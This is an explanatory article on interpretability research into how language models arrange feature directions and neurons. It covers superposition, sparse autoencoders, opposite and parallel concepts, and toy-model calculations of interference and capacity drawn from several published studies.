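# How concept directions and neurons are arranged in language models: core concepts, opposites and parallel concepts

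## Features, directions and neurons, and what it means for them to overlap

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and many concepts correspond to particular directions in the space of those vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must point partly towards or partly away from one another, and it is not obvious which ones.

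The distinction between good and bad bears on much more of what people write than suspension bridges do, so one might expect it to take up more of the vector. Hot and cold are opposites, but they come up in the same conversations about weather and food, so their directions could be opposite, close together, or not related in any particular way. King differs from queen roughly as man differs from woman, and the two differences may or may not be the same vector. Whether two concepts share neurons is a separate question, because they can use the same neurons even if their directions don't overlap at all.

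### Vectors and neurons in a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes the stream as a communication channel through which later layers can use whatever earlier layers add. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

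A layer has two parts. Its attention block moves information between tokens, and its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. The neurons are in the MLP's hidden layer. In the plainest version, neuron $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed input vector and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That gives the neuron's activation $a_j$. The neuron then contributes its own fixed output vector $v_j$, multiplied by $a_j$, so the whole block adds

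$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

to the stream. Llama 3.1 and several other recent models use a gated variant, in which each activation is a product of two terms and can go negative, but the sum has the same form. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Their output vectors land in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, whatever the neurons stand for.

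The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, one could multiply the residual stream vector by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read it. The model would behave exactly as before with completely different coordinates, so no single coordinate of the stream has a particular meaning. In the MLP's hidden layer, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so one can't change coordinates freely there, and there is some reason to study individual coordinates. It makes sense to measure angles between directions in either space, but one can ask which concepts share neurons only in the MLP.

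### Features as directions that add up

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, with a value saying how strongly it is present: that the text is in French, or that it mentions a dog. The additive picture holds that an activation vector $h$ is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this token and $w_i$ is its direction. The *linear representation hypothesis*, in its basic form, is the claim that a model's activations have this structure. The values themselves may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from values to vector has to be linear. One reason to find the hypothesis plausible is that each MLP neuron starts with a dot product, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

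The hypothesis is not settled for every feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. They list counterexamples to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in two of the models in their survey. They also describe a network that learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear readouts of black versus white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while readouts of "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. So when a linear readout fails, the researcher may have picked the wrong property. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that the paper's definition had combined the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim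 that features add and scale. He considers the second claim deeper, and a circle of weekdays can satisfy it.

Suppose now that all directions have length 1 and that a later layer measures feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. The result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The first term is the value of feature $i$. The other terms are *interference* from other active features. For directions of length 1, each coefficient $w_i \cdot w_j$ is the *cosine similarity* of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they are opposite. If "hot" and "cold" had a cosine similarity of 0.2, a text with a coldness of 5 would have a hotness reading of 1 even if nothing in it was hot. At a cosine similarity of −1, the reading would be −5, which might be appropriate for a temperature scale. In *superposition*,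 directions overlap but the feature values can still be recovered, typically with more features than dimensions.

Lack of room does not force a large overlap, such as a cosine of 0.5, on hot and cold or any other particular pair of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quote a classical bound: among $d$ directions of length 1 in a space of $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$, some pair must have a cosine of at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$ in absolute value. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016, and two random directions typically overlap by about as much. Small overlaps do add up. With 300 other features active at value 1, overlaps of that size and random sign would together shift a readout by about 0.27. But a cosine of 0.5 between two particular features needs a different explanation, and an obvious candidate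 is that their meanings are related. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points to a long literature on distributed representations in which features overlap for this reason.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates directions

In a trained model nobody knows the $f_i$ and $w_i$ in advance. The most common tool for estimating them without naming the concepts beforehand is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, or *latent*, has an encoder vector $e_i$ that detects it and a decoder vector $d_i$ that writes it. In the version of Templeton and colleagues, the encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

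$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and the decoder rebuilds $x$ as a constant vector plus $\sum_i z_i d_i$. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, which makes it costly to have many latents active at once. The decoder vectors then serve as estimates of concept directions, and the $z_i$ as estimates of the values. Much of the literature calls the latents themselves "features", which invites the reader to forget that they are estimates.

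SAE latents are rough estimates of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and roughly 65% of them were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions in their three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss a good deal. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's directions, and the angles between them, are the ones the model uses.

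The ReLU matters most for questions about opposites, because it sets every negative number to zero, so a latent is either off or positive. This suits a concept that a text either mentions or doesn't, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but is awkward for one with two opposite ends, such as temperature. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that two popular alternatives have the same restriction. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes any negatives among them. Zhu et al. argue that an SAE of this kind either splits an axis such as male–female into two latents or loses one side of it. Their own variant keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, and they show a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Most widely used SAEs still don't allow negative values, according to *Sign-Aware Gated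 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). So when an SAE has separate latents for hot and cold with opposite decoder vectors, the model may have a single signed feature that the SAE split because its latents can't be negative.

### Shared neurons and overlapping directions

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many units goes back at least to Hinton and colleagues in 1986, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A single neuron can also respond to several concepts, and researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Even though this neuron responds to both citations and Korean, the directions for those two concepts need not overlap.

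For an MLP with four neurons, we can write each feature's direction as the change it makes to the four activations. A −1 means the feature lowers the corresponding neuron's activation.

| Two directions | Neurons in common | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) | first and second | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) | first | 1 | 0.5 |
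| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) | first and second | −2 | −1 |

Two features with directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) use the same two neurons but don't interfere. If their values are $f$ and $g$, the first neuron changes by $f + g$ and the second by $f - g$. Both neurons are polysemantic, but half the sum of the two changes is exactly $f$ and half the difference is exactly $g$. If the second direction is (−1, −1, 0, 0) instead, both neurons change by $f - g$, so only the difference can be recovered. For example, values of 3 and 0 produce the same activations as values of 5 and 2. No information is lost if the two features never occur together, because the sign of the difference identifies which one is present.

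A list of the neurons that two concepts share does not determine the angle between their directions. Shi and colleagues show this with a rotation. If two features each have a neuron to themselves, rotating the code by 45 degrees spreads both features over both neurons but keeps them at a right angle. Overlapping directions do always share neurons, however, because a non-zero dot product requires at least one neuron with a non-zero entry in both vectors.

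Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition or rotation. Bricken and colleagues work through a model with one on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two and the model gives their tokens equal probability, the loss drops to about 0.7. Training for next-token prediction thus favours the ambiguous neuron, even though its activation doesn't distinguish between the two features.

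### Three meanings of a large activation

The question about good–bad is whether a *core concept*, one relevant to a large share of text, has large activations. "Large" could refer to the length of the direction $w_i$, the value $f_i$ on the tokens where the feature is active, or the feature's share of the variance (the total spread of $h$ over many tokens).

How much a feature contributes to the total variance depends on how often it is active as well as how large it is when active. A feature that varies independently of the others contributes $\lVert w_i \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Var}(f_i)$. If it is either off or on at a fixed value $a$, and its *density* (the share of tokens on which it is active) is $p$, the contribution is $p(1-p)\,a^2 \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. For example, if two features have directions of length 1, one that is active on half of all tokens at value 1 contributes 0.25, while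 one that is active on one token in a thousand at value 10 contributes about 0.1. The rare feature contributes less than half as much variance even though its value is ten times as large when it is active. A feature with the same value on every token would contribute nothing, even if that value were high, because it would only shift the average.

The activations alone also determine only the product of a feature's value $f_i$ and its direction $w_i$, because doubling $w_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves $h$ unchanged. Elhage and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their toy model, a small network that compresses synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them, because they choose the input values themselves. The length of a direction is therefore informative in that model. It is about 1 for a feature that the network fully represents and about 0 for one that it drops. Templeton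 and colleagues fix the length by convention, rescaling every SAE decoder vector to length 1 and multiplying the latent's activation by the old length. After this rescaling, SAE directions can't be compared by length, and a large activation means that the product is large.

### Three views of the arrangement

Elhage and colleagues' toy model supports the view that overlap is harmful, so training keeps directions from overlapping as far as the number of dimensions and the sparsity of the features allow. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the arrangement depends on which concepts occur together in text, because if "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, an overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct both. A third view treats a concept as an axis between two opposite words, with the same step leading from king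 to queen and from man to woman. Park and colleagues formalised this view for such pairs, in work that Lee and colleagues summarise.

The views differ on the sense in which a core concept should be large. If interference matters most, an important concept should get a full-length direction with little overlap, but no extra length. If co-occurrence matters most, a concept that varies together with many others should lie along the directions of greatest variance, even if the individual directions involved are short. The axis view is the least specific about size. On its most natural reading, a broad opposition such as good–bad would stand out because many words have a positive or negative value on it, and the axis could be any length.

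## The view that training minimises interference between features

Elhage and colleagues' toy model is the main reason to think a simple principle could predict how directions are arranged. Overlap does more harm to some pairs of features than to others. If training finds the arrangement that does the least harm, one can calculate which features should have their own dimension and which should point in opposite directions.

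### The model and its loss

Elhage and colleagues set each feature value $x_i$ to 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise draw it uniformly from between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the feature's density. A matrix $W$ with fewer rows than columns compresses the list of values $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. The network's attempt to recover the original values is

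$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Entry $i$ of $W^T W x$ is just the dot product $w_i \cdot h$, with all its interference terms. Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ is a weight that the researchers assign to errors on feature $i$. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be how much worse its predictions get without the feature.

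The model compresses with the matrix $W$ and reconstructs with its transpose, $W^T$. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post, explains that $W^T$ would recover $x$ exactly if the feature directions were perpendicular and had length 1, so it is a sensible decoder when they are close to that. When the network drops a feature, a positive bias $b_i$ supplies the feature's average value as a guess. A negative $b_i$ helps with features the network keeps, by pushing small false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

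Nothing interesting happens without the ReLU. A purely linear network does best by storing the most important features at right angles, one per dimension, and dropping the rest. Its loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (w_j \cdot w_i)^2,$$

so it pays for any overlap, positive or negative. With the ReLU, if a single feature is active at value 1 and the bias is zero, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i)^2$, and negative overlaps cost nothing. The same saving might be available to the MLP neurons of a transformer.

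### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues begin with a small network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two opposite pairs at right angles to each other and drops only the least important one. At 90%, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

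The pentagon is the first of these arrangements with positive interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. When one feature is active at value 1, the ReLU removes the false readings of −0.81 but not those of 0.31. A negative bias can shrink the remaining false readings but also lowers the correct one, and Elhage and colleagues observe that the vectors become slightly longer to compensate. With a bias of −0.1, for example, a feature needs a length of about 1.05 for an input of 1 to give an output of 1.

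All of this relies on few features being active together. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout recovers any single active feature exactly, but if all three are active at the same value, their vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

Larger toy models show similar shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of densities, and triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms appeared at others. The shapes often occupied perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

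### Two features in one dimension

The simplest example of the trade-off has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are independent, and each is 1 (active) with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With the antipodal code $W = [1, -1]$, the hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network reconstructs the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is exactly right unless both features are active. When both are active, $h = 0$ and the network outputs 0 for both, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the total is $p$. The antipodal code is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

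That comparison slightly understates how well the one-feature code can do, because the network could use its bias to output the second feature's average instead of 0. The error then falls to $p(1-p)$, and the antipodal code has the lower error only if $p$ is below one third.

| Case | Antipodal code | One feature, other read as 0 | One feature, other read as its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, $p = 0.05$ | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
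| Independent, $p = 0.3$ | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Never active together, $p = 0.05$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Never active together, $p = 0.3$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

At a density of 0.05, the antipodal code cuts the error roughly tenfold. At 0.3, it barely helps if the features are independent, but it still gives no error if they never occur together. The sign of the overlap matters. With $W = [1, 1]$, every activation of one feature produces a false reading of the other, and the total error is $2p$ whether or not the two ever occur together, which is worse than dropping one of them.

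Recovering the features also depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for independent features, the best linear readout of either feature from $h$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The feature values must also be non-negative, because otherwise the first feature at 1 would give the same $h$ as the second at −1.

Dense features can behave differently. Shi and colleagues recount a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original paper, for a version of the network without a bias. When both features are important and often active, their directions can line up near $W = [1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}]$, even though the features are independent. This result depends a good deal on the missing bias. For two equally important features that are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, merging them leaves a total error of 1/12.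 With a bias, the network could instead store one feature and guess the average of the other, which gives the same error.

Unequal importance changes the calculation, which matters for core concepts. Suppose the first feature has importance $r$ and density $q$, and the second has importance 1 and density $p$. The antipodal code has an expected loss of $(1+r)qp$, while dropping the second feature has an expected loss of $p$. Sharing is therefore better when $(1+r)q < 1$, however rare the second feature is. A feature that is active on 5% of tokens should share its dimension even if it is ten times as important as its partner, but a feature that is active on half of all tokens should not share with a less important one. In this small case, density therefore matters more than importance in determining whether a feature gets its own dimension.

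Elhage and colleagues also found that density affects the pentagon. They started with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. When they made one feature denser, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it sparser, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the remaining four into two antipodal pairs.

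### How features divide up the dimensions

One can put a number on how much of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an isolated antipodal pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. A feature that the network drops has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The five features in a pentagon, for example, add up to exactly 2. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

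Scherlis and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocating limited capacity among features. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss at a rate of at least $\lambda$ when the feature already has nearly all of one. The network drops a feature if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss at a rate below $\lambda$. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns, because if each addition reduced the loss by more than the last, every feature would get either a full dimension or none. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each allocation within the limits can be achieved by some set of directions, so it doesn't depend on this particular definition of capacity.

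To get explicit thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues solve a different toy model. It has to compute the single number $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ using too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Whether sharing pays depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally large:

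- If $k$ is 3 or less, the most important features get one dimension each and the network drops the rest.
- If $k$ is above 3, a feature gets its own dimension when $v_i > \lambda$, shares one when $v_i$ lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, and is dropped below that.

For a feature that is uniformly distributed around zero when active, the kurtosis $k$ is $1.8/p$, where $p$ is the feature's density. A density of 0.3 gives $k = 6$, and a density of 0.05 gives $k = 36$. Scherlis and colleagues' formulas can be applied to six features in three dimensions, five of them equally important. At a density of 0.3, the sixth feature shares a dimension when it is between about 0.5 and 1.6 times as important as the others. Above that range it gets its own dimension, and below it the feature is not represented. At a density of 0.05, the range for sharing widens to between about 0.09 and 2.3 times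 their importance.

In both toy models, the most important features tend to get whole dimensions, intermediate ones to share dimensions when features are sparse, and the least important ones to drop out. This is decent evidence that the trade-off is not specific to one set-up, because one network stores values and the other computes with them. But the models differ in the details that matter most for opposites. In the quadratic model, the penalty for overlap is $2\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, which is the same for positive and negative overlaps, so it does not favour antipodal pairs. All the features that share dimensions form one large block instead of small separate polytopes.

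### Features that occur together, and features that exclude each other

The calculations so far mostly treat features as independent, but features of real text are not. Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence. In a correlated set, all features are active on the same inputs, although their values vary independently. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

When two anti-correlated pairs of features shared two dimensions, the features in each pair ended up in opposite directions, while those in two correlated pairs ended up at right angles. With three correlated pairs, two dimensions no longer had room for right angles within each pair, and the paired features ended up side by side.

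A small calculation shows why features should be either perpendicular or close together. It uses two features that are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1 and no bias. At a right angle, there is no error. If the features have to be 60 degrees apart, and their vectors share whatever length minimises the error, the mean squared error is about 0.018 per feature when they are active. At 120 degrees, it is about 0.041. When the overlap is positive, each feature adds to the other's reading only when the other is active anyway, and shorter vectors can correct for the average excess, whereas a negative overlap makes each feature partly cancel the other.

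If the features are also dense enough, the network keeps only their sum, along a single direction, and discards their difference. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, no pair merged at densities up to about 0.05, one pair merged between about 0.05 and 0.15, and all three had merged by about 0.25.

On this account, positive overlap between features can help, at least compared with the available alternatives. The original paper already includes examples of this constructive interference, and the view that co-occurrence shapes the geometry builds on it. The two views differ mainly in which arrangement is preferred. For Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together should be at right angles if there is room, and close together only if there isn't.

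The same preference appeared in a larger network, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The features in each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the overlaps were between the sets. If the same holds in language models, the features active in a recipe would interfere little with one another, though each might overlap with a feature active in a patent application.

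### Predictions for core, opposite and parallel concepts

A core concept should get a dimension to itself, or nearly so. Its vector should not be longer, though, because Elhage and colleagues' network has to reproduce each feature's value at its original size, however important the feature is.

Both halves of this prediction need qualification. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the squared length of a feature with its own dimension equals its importance, because importance in that model is a coefficient in the number the network must compute, not a weight on errors. Elhage and colleagues' result about length also depends on using the same matrix to write features and to read them. If a later layer has separate reading weights, halving a direction and doubling the corresponding reading weights changes nothing, so the loss alone does not fix the length. The prediction that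 a core concept gets an unshared dimension can also fail. Scherlis and colleagues reran Elhage and colleagues' model with six features in three dimensions and found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions. A language model presumably has many more features than dimensions, which makes the first case the greater concern. The prediction may still hold because core concepts are often active, and sharing a dimension with a frequently active feature adds a lot to the loss.

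In this theory, whether two features should have opposite directions depends on how often they are active together, not on what they mean. Features that are never active together are good candidates, and "hot" and "cold" qualify if no token is about both something hot and something cold. However, "hot" is also rarely active in tax law or Python code, so features for those are candidates too. A direction has only one exact opposite, and the theory gives no reason why "cold" should have it. If "hot" and "cold" are often active on the same tokens, for instance in a passage comparing two climates, the theory predicts that their directions will be at right angles or, if that isn't possible, have a positive overlap.

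Exact antipodal pairs can't be the general rule in a very crowded space. Isolated pairs hold two features per dimension, so a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions would hold 8,192 features. If the model stores a million, the average capacity per feature is at most about 0.004 of a dimension, far below the 0.5 that each feature has in an antipodal pair. The view still supports a weaker prediction, that features which exclude each other should overlap negatively more often than features which occur together.

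On this view, parallel concepts have no special relation. If features are independent, equally important and equally dense, relabelling them does not change the loss, so nothing in training favours an arrangement in which the step from king to queen equals the step from man to woman. The two steps could still be equal if "king" is not a single feature but the sum of a royalty feature and a male feature, and similarly for the other words. Both steps would then be the female direction minus the male direction, and the parallel would come from adding features rather than from pressure to avoid interference. Elhage and colleagues mention the well-known word arithmetic with king and queen as a sign that features are directions that add up.

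### Do angles measure interference?

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, object to measuring interference by the overlap of directions alone. Two directions can have a large cosine similarity and hardly ever interfere, because the features are rarely active together or have small values when they are. They propose a measure of *effective interference*,

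$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 that is active together on one token in 10,000, with an average product of 4, scores 0.0002. A pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that is active together on a tenth of tokens, with an average product of 1, scores 0.005, which is 25 times as much.

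Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. During training, the total squared overlap between the SAEs' directions rose, so the directions as a whole did not spread out, but the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. In the most restricted SAE, which had no bias and used the same unit-length vectors for its encoder and decoder, latents that were often and strongly active together ended up close to perpendicular. Relaxing any of these restrictions moved some such pairs towards positive overlap. With fully separate encoders and decoders, the positive and negative interactions between latents together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs generally minimise interference.

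The objection is fair for cosine similarity and capacity. In the two-feature example, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 whether the pair's error is 0.18 or 0. But the objection mostly doesn't apply to the toy model itself. Elhage and colleagues' loss is an average over inputs, so it already accounts for how often features are active together and how large they are, which is why anti-correlated features end up opposite each other. The near-perpendicular latents in the restricted SAEs are also to be expected from the toy model's results on correlated features.

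Effective interference counts only inputs on which both features are active, so it misses false readings that occur when only one is. Two mutually exclusive features with the code $W = [1, 1]$ score exactly zero, even though the toy network's readout shows both as present whenever either is. A decoder-based measure can ignore such false readings in an SAE because the encoder has already determined which latents are off, but a later layer that reads the residual stream directly has no encoder to do this. Costa and Tolooshams also say that their measure describes the features an SAE has learned and not the underlying concepts, so the changes they observed in training are evidence about how SAEs arrange their dictionaries, and only indirectly about Pythia.

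A more basic doubt is that the toy model is trained to recover every feature's value accurately, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value accurately. If "December" and "Christmas" lead to nearly the same predictions in some context, confusing them there adds little to the loss, so the pressure to keep their directions apart is weak.

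## The view that the arrangement follows which concepts occur together in text

A network's readout of "Christmas" may also respond a little to "December". Prieto and colleagues argue that this extra response is often a good guess rather than an error, because the two words tend to occur in the same passages. If they are right, one could predict which directions overlap by counting how often concepts appear together in text.

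### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues use the network of Elhage and colleagues, with $d$ features and $m$ dimensions. Its reconstruction of a single feature is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If $w_i$ has length 1, the signal alone equals $f_i$, so any interference is an error. If $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ is 0.5, the signal supplies half of $f_i$, and the output is right only if the other features reliably add up to the missing half.

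The simplest case is two features that always have the same value $f$. With one dimension and $W = [1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}]$, each readout gets $f/2$ from its own feature and $f/2$ from the other, so both reconstructions are exact even without the ReLU.

The general version of this is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most and discards the variation along all others. Suppose the network has no ReLU, and measure every feature relative to its average. The best $W^T W$ is then the projection onto the top $m$ principal components of the feature values. If $\varepsilon_i = f_i - \hat f_i$ is the remaining error, rearranging the formula for $\hat f_i$ gives

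$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, f_i - \varepsilon_i.$$

When the features vary in at most $m$ independent ways, the projection loses nothing and $\varepsilon_i$ is zero. The interference is then exactly proportional to the feature it interferes with.

For example, suppose that in every passage the values of the twelve months, relative to their averages, follow a cosine wave around the calendar. In a passage centred on January, January is highest and July is lowest. Two dimensions are then enough to store all twelve months, and the dot product of two months' directions is $\tfrac{1}{6}\cos(30° \times \text{months apart})$. In the January passage, January itself contributes only a sixth of its own readout. December and February contribute an eighth each. July contributes another sixth, because its below-average value is multiplied by its negative overlap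 with January.

This meets the usual definition of superposition, and Prieto and colleagues call it *linear superposition* because the decoder needs no ReLU. One could object that a network like this stores only two features, which together give the time of year, and that the twelve months are readings of those two. The mathematics is the same under either description, but the objection shows how much the constructive case depends on the features varying in fewer independent ways than there are features.

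It also explains why Elhage and colleagues saw correlated features merge instead of forming a circle. Prieto and colleagues point out that all the principal components in Elhage and colleagues' data carried substantial variance. PCA with too few dimensions would have put both members of a correlated pair at the same point.

### Weight decay

Many networks are trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights and favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the sum of squares for $d$ features is about $d$. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, the sum is exactly $m$. In the months example, the sum is 2 for the projection and about 12 for the solution that relies on the ReLU.

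With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the comparison is 200 against 10,000. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because a filtering network with only 200 dimensions wouldn't represent all 10,000 features, and a projection is accurate only if the discarded components carry little variance. Still, when two solutions have similar errors, weight decay favours the one in which correlated features help reconstruct each other.

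### Twelve features in a circle

To see when a network with a ReLU learns this solution, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve on–off features arranged like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a point on the calendar, and features near that point were more likely to be on. They then trained networks with and without a ReLU, for various values of $m$.

The linear network learned the principal components, as expected. The ReLU network learned the same circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored the features in antipodal pairs, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. With twelve, every feature got its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

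The switch presumably happens at six dimensions because that is exactly enough for six antipodal pairs. So even in data built around a circle, correlation produces a circle only if the network also has too few dimensions to give each pair its own, or is trained in a way that keeps its weights small.

In this experiment, antipodal pairs replaced the circle at two features per dimension, and language models probably have many more features per dimension than that. The comparison is loose, because the arrangement also depends on how often features are active together.

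### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Correlations in real text are much messier. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each training sample records which of these words occur in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring their order and how often each occurs. The network has to reconstruct that list from $m$ numbers.

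With 200 dimensions, words for sports, sciences and other topics formed visible clusters in two-dimensional maps of the directions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, which fits the argument about squared weights. Such maps can distort distances, but two other mapping methods gave similar clusters.

The months formed a circle in calendar order in a network with 1,000 dimensions. They form the same circle in the raw data, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear readout recovered them with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. Seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with, so "Christmas" was near "December".

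The overlap helped the network reconstruct words. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network only the word "Christmas", it reconstructed a value of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word, interference from other words brought the reconstruction closer to 1. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from reconstructing "Christmas" in every passage about December, but as a result it reconstructed the word only weakly when the passage was about something unrelated. If a passage named all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

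"Beatles" was a more extreme case. The network hardly reconstructed the word when it appeared alone, but across real passages its $R^2$ was above 0.5. In effect, the network reconstructed it from the surrounding words, including the band members' surnames.

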